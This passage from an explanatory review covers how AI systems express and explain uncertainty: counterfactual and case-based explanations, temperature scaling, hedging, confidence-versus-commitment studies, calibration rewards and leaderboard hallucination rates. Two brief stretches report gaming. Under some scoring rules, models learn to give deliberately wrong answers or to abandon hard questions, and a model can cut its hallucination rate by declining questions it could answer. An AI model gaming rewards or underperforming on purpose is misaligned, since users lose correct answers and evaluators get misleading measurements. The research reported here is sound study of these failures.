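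The split is even harder to make for language models. Gillis and Trappenberg list it as an open problem whether a principled version exists for free-form text. *Position* (2025) argues that the two categories are too simple to help developers of chatbots and other language-model agents, which hold conversations over several turns. For example, a chatbot can clear up an unclear question by asking what the user meant.

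Ordinary uncertainty scores for language models work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty, according to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). If a question has many good answers, such as a request for a French novel, the model's samples differ even though nothing is wrong, and the score overstates the uncertainty. If a question is ambiguous, the model tends to pick one reading and answer confidently, so the score understates the uncertainty. The models almost never asked for clarification.

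One way to find out why a model is uncertain is to clarify the question in several ways and compare the answers, an existing method described in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026). Suppose a user asks, "When did the world war end?" If the model always answers 1918 when the question specifies the First World War and 1945 when it specifies the Second, the uncertainty comes from the question. If its answers to one of the clarified questions vary, it lacks knowledge. Every clarification requires more runs of the model, which *Mind the Ambiguity* considers too slow for answering medical questions.

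Even a perfect split of uncertainty into kinds would not show its cause. Ana's blurred scan and the conflicting test results of Chloe, the third patient, could both count as noise, but they call for different next steps. To tell them apart, a doctor has to know which part of the input caused the uncertainty.

### Changing the facts to change the score

One way to explain a confidence score is to change a few facts about the case and see how the score changes. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output, or the confidence in it, to change. Most such explanations concern the prediction, as when a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. The method of Le and colleagues keeps the prediction the same and explains only the confidence.

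The user starts with a question of the form "Why is the confidence score 57.8% and not below 45%?" The 45% is a threshold, *T*, that the user chooses. If *x* stands for the facts of the case, *x*′ for an altered version and *U* for the confidence score, the program looks for the *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x*′‖ + |*U*(*x*′) − *T*|

The first term is the size of the change to the facts. The program weights each difference by how much that fact usually varies between people, so that changes in age and working hours can be added together. The second term is the distance between the new score and the threshold. Together they favour small changes that take the score just past the threshold.

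The search also has two constraints. The new score must be on the other side of the threshold from the old one, so an explanation of why the score is not below 45% has to reach a score below 45%. The predicted class must also stay the same, because the score is the margin between the probabilities of the two classes and could cross the threshold when the prediction changes. For example, if the model predicts an income below $50,000 and a change to the facts gives a 70% probability of an income above $50,000, the margin is 40%, which is below the threshold. But the model now makes the opposite prediction, so the change doesn't explain its confidence in the original prediction.

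The score of 57.8% is the one that Le and colleagues report in the income example from the previous section. It concerns a married 63-year-old with a high-school education who works 12 hours a week in a service job. With a threshold of 45%, the method finds two alternatives, both of which change only the occupation:

| Occupation | Confidence score (margin) | Probability of an income below $50,000 |
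|---|---|---|
| Service (actual) | 57.8% | 79% |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71% |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65% |

If both changes of occupation count as equally large, the formula selects "skilled specialty", because 42.1% is closer to the threshold. The user learns that the service job is one reason for the model's confidence, and can check whether the person's recorded occupation is correct.

A counterfactual can also show that a model gives one fact more weight than a user thinks it deserves. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is 91.5% confident that a divorced or widowed 34-year-old earns less than $50,000. If only the person's marital status changed to married, the score would be 43.6%. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 96% and 72% for the prediction.

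These explanations describe how the model behaves, not what causes the outcome it predicts. In the previous section's example of an employee who may leave, the score would fall from 70% to 40% if the employee's daily rate were 400 instead of 300. But a pay rise might not persuade the employee to stay, because the model learned from past records in which people on higher pay may have stayed for other reasons, such as seniority.

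Le and colleagues present the results in two ways. An example-based explanation is a table of alternatives like the one above, where each alternative can change several facts at once. A graph varies only one fact but shows the score for every value of it, so a reader can see the trend.

### What people learned from the counterfactuals

Le and colleagues tested both formats in two studies with 90 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One study used the income predictions, and the other used predictions of whether employees would leave a company. In each study, 30 people saw examples, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation.

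All participants answered the same ten questions. Each question described three people for whom the model made the same prediction, and participants had to choose the one for whom its confidence was highest. A correct choice earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Guessing at random would lose an average of one point per question. Participants then rated their trust in the model on a ten-point scale.

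In both studies, people who saw either kind of explanation scored higher and reported more trust than people who saw none (p < .005). People's understanding of the model did not differ significantly between examples and graphs. Graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than examples in the income study, but not in the employee study.

The gain in understanding is less impressive than it sounds because the explanations nearly gave away the answers. For example, one question described three people who differed only in occupation, and the explanation showed the model's confidence for each of those occupations in a similar case. Participants also gave written reasons for their choices. About nine in ten or more of the correct answers on categories such as occupation relied on matching the question to the explanation, with no mention of a general pattern.

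Matching worked because the model was a logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact. If changing only a person's occupation from service worker to manager lowers the confidence in one case, it also does so in any other case with the same prediction. In a neural network, the effect of an occupation can depend on age or education, so a person who applied the explanation for one case to another could be wrong.

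The written comments also revealed several common misreadings:

- **Treating codes as amounts.** The employee data used numbers for categories such as job level, and many people assumed that a higher number always meant higher confidence. This accounted for 39 of the 41 errors about categories among people who saw examples, and 21 of 27 among people who saw graphs. It never happened in the income study, where the categories had names.
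- **Reading the scale backwards.** In the income study, people often chose the lowest confidence instead of the highest, or reversed a trend. Reversed trends accounted for 23 of 24 errors about continuous facts, such as age, among people who saw examples.
- **Looking for the nearest example.** One question offered daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. A participant chose 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the explanation, although lower pay meant higher confidence that the employee would leave.
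- **Refusing to extend a trend.** Some people who saw graphs said they couldn't answer when a value was outside the range on the graph.

Designers can prevent some of these errors by naming categories and drawing graphs that cover every likely value.

The studies tested whether people could predict the model's confidence. Participants didn't have to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the higher trust ratings don't show that people would trust the model more when it was right. Le and colleagues left the study of decision-making for later work.

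### Counterfactuals for images

Changing one fact at a time makes little sense for a photograph, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. A program that can change any pixel can often make a model confident by adding what looks like random noise, which explains nothing to a person. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presents Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that avoids this problem and works for tables of data as well as images.

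CLUE uses a second neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Because this network has learned from real images, most lists produce realistic images. To explain an image the model is uncertain about, CLUE compresses it and adjusts the numbers in small steps to lower the sum of the model's uncertainty and the distance from the original. After each step, it rebuilds the image and measures both. It stops when the sum no longer falls much, or after at most 35 steps. The user sees the original with the changed parts highlighted. In a badly written digit, the highlighted part might be a stroke near the bottom that makes it look like two different digits.

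CLUE finds a similar input about which the model would be sure. Unlike the method of Le and colleagues, it has no threshold, and in the main experiments the model could give a different answer for the new input. Antorán and colleagues suggest using CLUE only when the model is uncertain, because the prediction may then well be wrong, and an explanation of the prediction itself could reflect chance effects of training.

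They tested CLUE on 40 graduate students in machine learning, using data on law students' grades and on criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case about which the model was uncertain and a similar case about which it was certain. Participants had to judge whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when other people had picked it or it was chosen at random, and 53% when a simpler method had generated it. Guessing would give 50%. Only ten people, all with technical training, took each version. Like Le and colleagues' participants, they were predicting the model's behaviour, not making decisions with its help.

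CLUE's explanations depend on how well its network rebuilds the images. Antorán and colleagues found that a network with too little capacity smoothed away unusual details it could not reproduce, and CLUE then highlighted those details as causes of uncertainty even if they had nothing to do with it. A single counterfactual also shows only one way to make a model certain, though there may be several. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to find several different explanations for one case, and to summarise what makes the model uncertain about a group of cases.

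### Written explanations for fact-checking

A second method called CLUE, short for Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations, writes a short text about why a language model is unsure whether a claim is true. It comes from Sun and colleagues, whose criticism of bare scores in fact-checking appeared in the previous section, and it does not involve counterfactuals.

Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds. One passage reports "fewer colds" among people who took it, and another reports "no difference". The program first asks the language model for a verdict and measures the model's uncertainty by entropy, as in the previous section.

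Next, the program looks for pairs of phrases that influenced the verdict, such as "fewer colds" and "no difference". It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs other tokens as it processes each one. A model has many sets of attention weights, called heads. The program takes the head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict and finds strongly connected groups of words in different passages. Another language model, GPT-4o, then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

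Finally, the original model writes the explanation. In the simpler version, the prompt lists the three most important pairs and asks how they affect the model's certainty. The other version also steers the model's attention toward those phrases. In 100 selected attention heads, it multiplies the weight of every other token by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Phrases that had 20% of a head's attention would then have 20 / (20 + 0.8), or about 96%.

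Sun and colleagues tested both versions with three open models on 600 health claims from HealthVer and 600 claims from DRUID, which contains the kind of claims that professional fact-checkers examine. Each claim was paired with two passages of evidence. For comparison, each model also wrote explanations from a prompt that told it to find the relevant phrases itself.

A good explanation of uncertainty has to meet several standards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model works) from plausibility (whether it makes sense to people). An explanation can sound convincing and still have little to do with the model's calculation. A third standard is utility, or whether the explanation helps people reach their goal.

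To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the claim or the evidence and recorded how much the entropy changed. They also checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention words that change the entropy a lot more often than words that barely affect it. The table gives the correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to 1:

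| Model | Claims | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the ordinary prompt, the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. CLUE reversed this tendency in every case, and steering improved the result further. But even the highest correlation, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Sun and colleagues report that four of the six correlations with steering are statistically significant, but they treat 12 altered versions of the same claim as independent in their test, which probably makes the results look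 more certain than they are.

The explanations also left out many of the phrases the program had found. With steering, they mentioned 15% to 44% of the pairs listed in the prompt, and 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned were not on that list. However, a separate program judged that 68% to 85% of the steered explanations supported the model's verdict, compared with 53% to 74% of those from the ordinary prompt.

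DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason step by step, did better on HealthVer. Its correlation was 0.12 with the ordinary prompt, already higher than any figure in the table, and 0.18 with CLUE and steering. Stronger models may therefore need less help. All the models in these tests are small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

Mistakes at one stage can carry over into the final text. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs of phrases by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% correctly. In 35 pairs, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". The explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 wrongly labelled pairs, so a reader could be told that two passages are unrelated when they agree.

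Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues conclude that people preferred CLUE, because one of its explanations came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. However, two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would put one of them first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were also nearly equal, at 1.97 for the ordinary prompt and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE. Participants rarely agreed with one another, with 18 of the 20 agreement scores below 0.16 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

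Sun and colleagues' study provides little evidence that people find CLUE's explanations more plausible. It did not test whether the explanations are useful, since participants did not have to judge whether a claim was true, and it did not compare them with a score or a hedge.

CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence. It might help Chloe's doctor see which test results disagree if the results were written out as text, but it could not reveal that Ben's condition was rare in the training data. It also needs the model's attention weights, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only through an online service.

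*U-Space* (2026), another method that uses a model's internal workings, looks for the point in the model's reasoning where uncertainty arises. It measures the model's internal state at each token along a few directions, each linked to an interpretable concept. This produces a token-by-token map of uncertainty, which the method can also condense into a single score. If a model reasons through ten steps and the map shows uncertainty only at the fourth, a user could start by checking that step. Unlike measuring agreement between samples, this method doesn't require the model to answer the question several times.

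### Confidence from similar cases

Case-based measures calculate the score from the reasons, whereas all the previous methods start with a score and then look for reasons. Le and colleagues describe one such measure, Interpretable Confidence Measures, which van der Waa and colleagues published in 2020 and which derives confidence from similar past cases. In a simple version, a program could find the ten earlier patients most like the present one and check how often the model's diagnosis was right. If it was right for eight of them, the score is 80%, and the ten patients are the explanation. Gillis and Trappenberg mention a related "trust score", which is based on whether a prediction agrees with the classes of the nearest known cases.

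A doctor can inspect the ten cases and object that three of them are not comparable. This is harder with a counterfactual, which may describe a person who never existed. But the score depends on how the program defines similarity, just as a frequency depends on which patients it counts. The developer also has to keep the past cases and be allowed to show them, which may be difficult with medical records. If no past patient closely resembles Ben, the program would still select the ten nearest and could give a score of 80%, so the display should also show how similar they are.

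## Does stated certainty track correctness?

The arguments for numbers, for words and for reasons all depend on a system being right more often when it expresses more certainty. If it isn't, a threshold based on the consequences of errors will let through the wrong answers, a hedge will mislead even people who interpret it correctly, and an explanation will give reasons for a score that nobody should use. Tests of classifiers and language models have usually found some connection between certainty and correctness, but often a weak one. Training can strengthen or destroy this connection.

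### Temperature scaling

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two labels. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was not true of newer, larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165.

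The likely reason is that training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right label. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score further only by becoming more confident, which a large network can do. It stays confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. In one run, the late stage of training cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy had good reason to continue.

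Guo and colleagues recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, *T*, before applying softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit for label *k*. The developer picks the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence. In the earlier softmax example, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Setting *T* = 2 halves the logits and changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The top label doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

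For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which let every logit affect every other, raised the ECE to 0.255 because it had too many parameters for the available examples.

Temperature scaling improves calibration but does little to improve discrimination, and with two labels it can't change the order of the scores. The temperature also suits only cases like those the developer used to choose it.

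### Hedges and repeated answers

Chatbot users usually see only text, so they don't see corrections to the token probabilities. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether the hedges in that text matched the models' own uncertainty. They asked five GPT and Gemini models factual questions and sampled 20 more answers to each question. Like Liu and Cohan, they measured confidence as the share of samples that did not contradict the original answer.

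Another language model then rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score was 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence. If a model answered "1961" without hedging but half its samples gave other years, the score would be 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Yona and colleagues averaged these scores over ten bands of confidence, giving each band equal weight, so a model that never hedged would score about 0.5 overall.

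With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged, even though their average confidence on the harder of the two question sets was at most about 0.8. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70. The models still hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge others that varied between samples.

Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model could score 0.75 without distinguishing any answer from any other. If it added "possibly" to every answer, with a constant decisiveness of 0.5, it would be off by 0.25 on average. Models also have difficulty choosing the right words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4, chose phrases consistently but inaccurately even when the prompt supplied the probability.

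### Confidence and the choice to answer

Stated confidence can fail in a different way, by tracking what the model will do with an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind in three steps, each with its own query:

1. The model answered a question.
2. It saw the question and its answer again and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a scale of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another version, it gave a number from 0 to 100.
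3. It saw the question and answer once more, without the rating, and chose whether to commit or abstain. If it committed, a fictitious user would receive the answer. If it abstained, the user would receive "I don't know".

The query for the rating did not mention the later choice, so Kumaran could check whether the rating better predicted correctness or the choice.

Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 did this without writing out any reasoning. They answered factual questions with four options and harder science and engineering questions with ten. For comparison, Kumaran also calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the options, after temperature scaling on separate questions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. At GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 on the factual questions, a raw probability of 99% falls to 57% if the other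 three options share the remaining 1% equally.

Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the labels predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. The calibrated token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Numbers from 0 to 100 predicted correctness about as poorly as the labels. On the ten-option questions, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 more than 98% of the time, though only about 60% of those answers were right.

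The table shows the AUROC of both measures on the factual questions:

| Model | Labels: correctness | Labels: commit or abstain | Token probabilities: correctness | Token probabilities: commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In all eight combinations, the labels predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities mostly predicted both about equally well, but not for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on the factual questions.

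The wording of the last query does not explain the pattern. The original version included the warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions instead of 72%, but the labels still predicted the choice better than correctness.

### Ruling out a simple threshold

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 60% and abstains otherwise. Its confidence will then perfectly predict whether it answers, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicts correctness.

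To test this explanation, Kumaran subtracted from each rating the part that the token probability could predict, and examined the remainder. Suppose answers with a token probability of 0.60 have an average rating of 0.80. Among these, an answer rated 0.90 has a remainder of +0.10, and one rated 0.70 has a remainder of −0.10. Kumaran reasoned that if a rating is only a noisy report of the evidence for an answer, the remainder is random error and should predict neither correctness nor the choice.

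Kumaran removed from the labels whatever the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities whatever the labels could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer, that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

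The test rules out the simplest threshold account, in which the model bases its choice on the same evidence as the token probabilities and the rating is a noisy report of that evidence. The rating could still be the model's estimate of its chance of being right, if that estimate is poor and the model applies a threshold to it when choosing. For example, a person who wrongly feels sure of an answer will rate it highly and also act on it, so the error in the rating will predict the action but not the correctness.

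Under either account, the labels and numbers give someone deciding whether to believe an answer little information beyond the token probabilities. When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict correctness, the token probabilities alone contributed 42% to 87% of what the measures jointly explained. The labels and numbers typically added about 2% each.

Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. Its AUROC was 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran then shifted the internal state in a direction associated with low stated confidence but not with low token probability, and the model abstained more often. This suggests that whatever produces the confidence ratings also influences the choice to abstain, though Kumaran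 ran this experiment on only one model.

### Reasoning models

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so Kumaran repeated the behavioural tests with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode. Each model answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with free-form answers. The labels predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16.

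The token probabilities, however, no longer had a clear advantage. The labels predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran could calculate token probabilities. On hard graduate-level questions, for example, Qwen 3's labels had an AUROC of 0.64 and its token probabilities 0.56. In a reasoning model, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it down, so the final token gets a probability close to 1 even if other answers were likely earlier. For some question sets, Kumaran therefore read the probabilities 95% of the way through the reasoning, but this still measures them at only one point in a long text.

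This weakens the case against stated confidence for these models. Stated confidence may be no worse than the token probability of the answer, and it is available even when providers don't release probabilities. It is still a weak guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.70 in the seven combinations. The evidence for a separate readiness to commit is also weaker here, because removing the token probability from a rating no longer removes most of the evidence about correctness.

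### Training hedges to match the samples

Prompts did little to improve the hedges in the 2024 study, so Eikema, Ilia and colleagues trained models to hedge instead (*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, 2025). Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, needs a list of questions but no correct answers.

The program samples ten answers to each question and compares each answer with the other nine. Suppose a question asks who directed a film, and six of the ten answers give the same name. Each of those six agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56. A table based on how people interpret words like "likely" assigns that word to confidences between 0.55 and 0.70. Another language model then adds the hedge to the answer, as in "It is likely that…". The original model trains on the hedged versions of all ten answers, so it learns to hedge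 a single answer without sampling others.

Eikema and colleagues tried this on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,654 questions. Faithfulness, measured much as Yona and colleagues did, rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking the untrained models to hedge had produced only 0.55 to 0.59. A simpler version, which added a separate sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, scored 0.59 to 0.73. For the largest model, faithfulness also improved on two other question sets, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

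These averages are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer with "possibly", so they aren't enough to show that the models hedge selectively. The sample outputs vary sensibly. One trained model correctly named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* and called this "very likely". Asked about another film, it replied that a certain man was "unlikely" to have directed it. That may describe its samples accurately, but it is an odd way to answer the question. The table even assigns "impossible" to an answer that none of the other nine samples supports.

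A more serious limitation is that the hedges match how much the samples agree, not whether they are correct. Eikema and colleagues chose this target because they wanted the model to report its existing beliefs without changing them. The method will therefore teach a model to call a misconception "certain" if all ten samples repeat it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train for correctness directly when they have questions with known answers. They already use such questions to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This encourages guessing, and the reward is the same whether the model states its guess confidently or cautiously.

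Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, *q*, along with the answer, and added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
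|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model earns most by stating 60%, the true chance. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, so the model does worse if it overstates or understates its confidence. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

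Squaring the error removes the incentive to overstate confidence. If the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would receive an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 at 60% confidence, but only 0.40 at 100% confidence. Training would then push the model to state 100% confidence in any answer with a better than even chance of being correct. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error is one of several proper rules.

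Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make the answers less certain. With the usual reward, the model reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, about what it would get by always claiming 100% confidence. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69.

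Changing the training reward improved calibration much more than changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained in the usual way to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.40 before reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training with the usual reward and 0.21 after training with the new one. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in two contradictory answers to the same question. On mathematics, a separate model trained to spot wrong answers matched the new method's ECE of 0.10 and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but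 this approach requires running a second model.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

If a developer trains a model with a proper scoring rule but doesn't also reward correct answers, the model's easiest way to be well calibrated is to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the squared-error penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, scores −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores a perfect 0.

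Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four sets of questions, using either the squared error alone or the logarithmic loss alone, which VOCAL uses to fit values to hedges. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets.

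Keeping the reward for correctness is not always enough, because the penalty may outweigh it. If the squared-error penalty counts double, an answer with an accurate confidence earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions like those in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, with some of the source texts removed:

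| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty had almost no effect on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

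The logarithmic loss is even riskier because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. Even with a reward of 1 for correctness, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A scaled-down version did not cause this damage in the tests.

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model abstain. Under a rule proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points, so a model with a 75% chance of being right can expect to score 0, the same as abstaining, and should abstain if its chance is lower. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this rule over many thresholds produces scoring rules that reward both accuracy and accurate confidence. The combination used by Damani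 and colleagues is one of them.

Later work extends the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Eikema, Damani, Tan and their colleagues all used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so their results don't show how well these methods would work on the largest models.

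### Guessing by leading models in late 2026

The most widely reported figures for leading models concern guessing and come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and is intended to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

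Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

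This rate measures abstention, not calibration, because it takes no account of stated confidence. Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Each gets 60 out of 100 questions right:

- **Model A** answers everything. It states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its calibration is perfect, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never declines.
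- **Model B** declines 36 questions and gets 60 of the other 64 right. Its hallucination rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. But it states 60% confidence for every answer when 94% of them are right, so its ECE is 0.34.

Model A would suit someone who reads the confidence scores and checks the doubtful answers, and Model B someone who accepts every answer without checking.

A model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose it gets 60 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, for a rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%. If it also declined 20 of the questions it got right, its rate would fall to 24 out of 60, or 40%, although it would make as many errors and be less useful. In one set of results published by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

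The test's main score makes up for this by also counting right answers. Artificial Analysis adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining, on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the example, declining the extra 20 questions would cut the score from 36 to 16. To score high, a model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, so some wrong answers result from sensible risks.

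A model can therefore score high while guessing a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and scored 43, one point behind the leader at the time. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, nearly three-quarters of those it didn't get right. They come from the original version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

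## Do people use certainty statements well?

A confidence score that tracks correctness still doesn't help someone who misreads or ignores it. In most experiments, people respond to an AI's confidence. But they tend to take it at face value, and they learn to correct for a misleading score only if they soon find out which answers were wrong.

### What people think a percentage means

Chatbot users attach several meanings to a figure such as "85% confident", as Warren, Eser and colleagues found in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). In March 2025, they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The interviewees variously took a percentage to mean:

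- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites

One interviewee also took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to check it herself. Several people switched between meanings of "confidence" during the interview.

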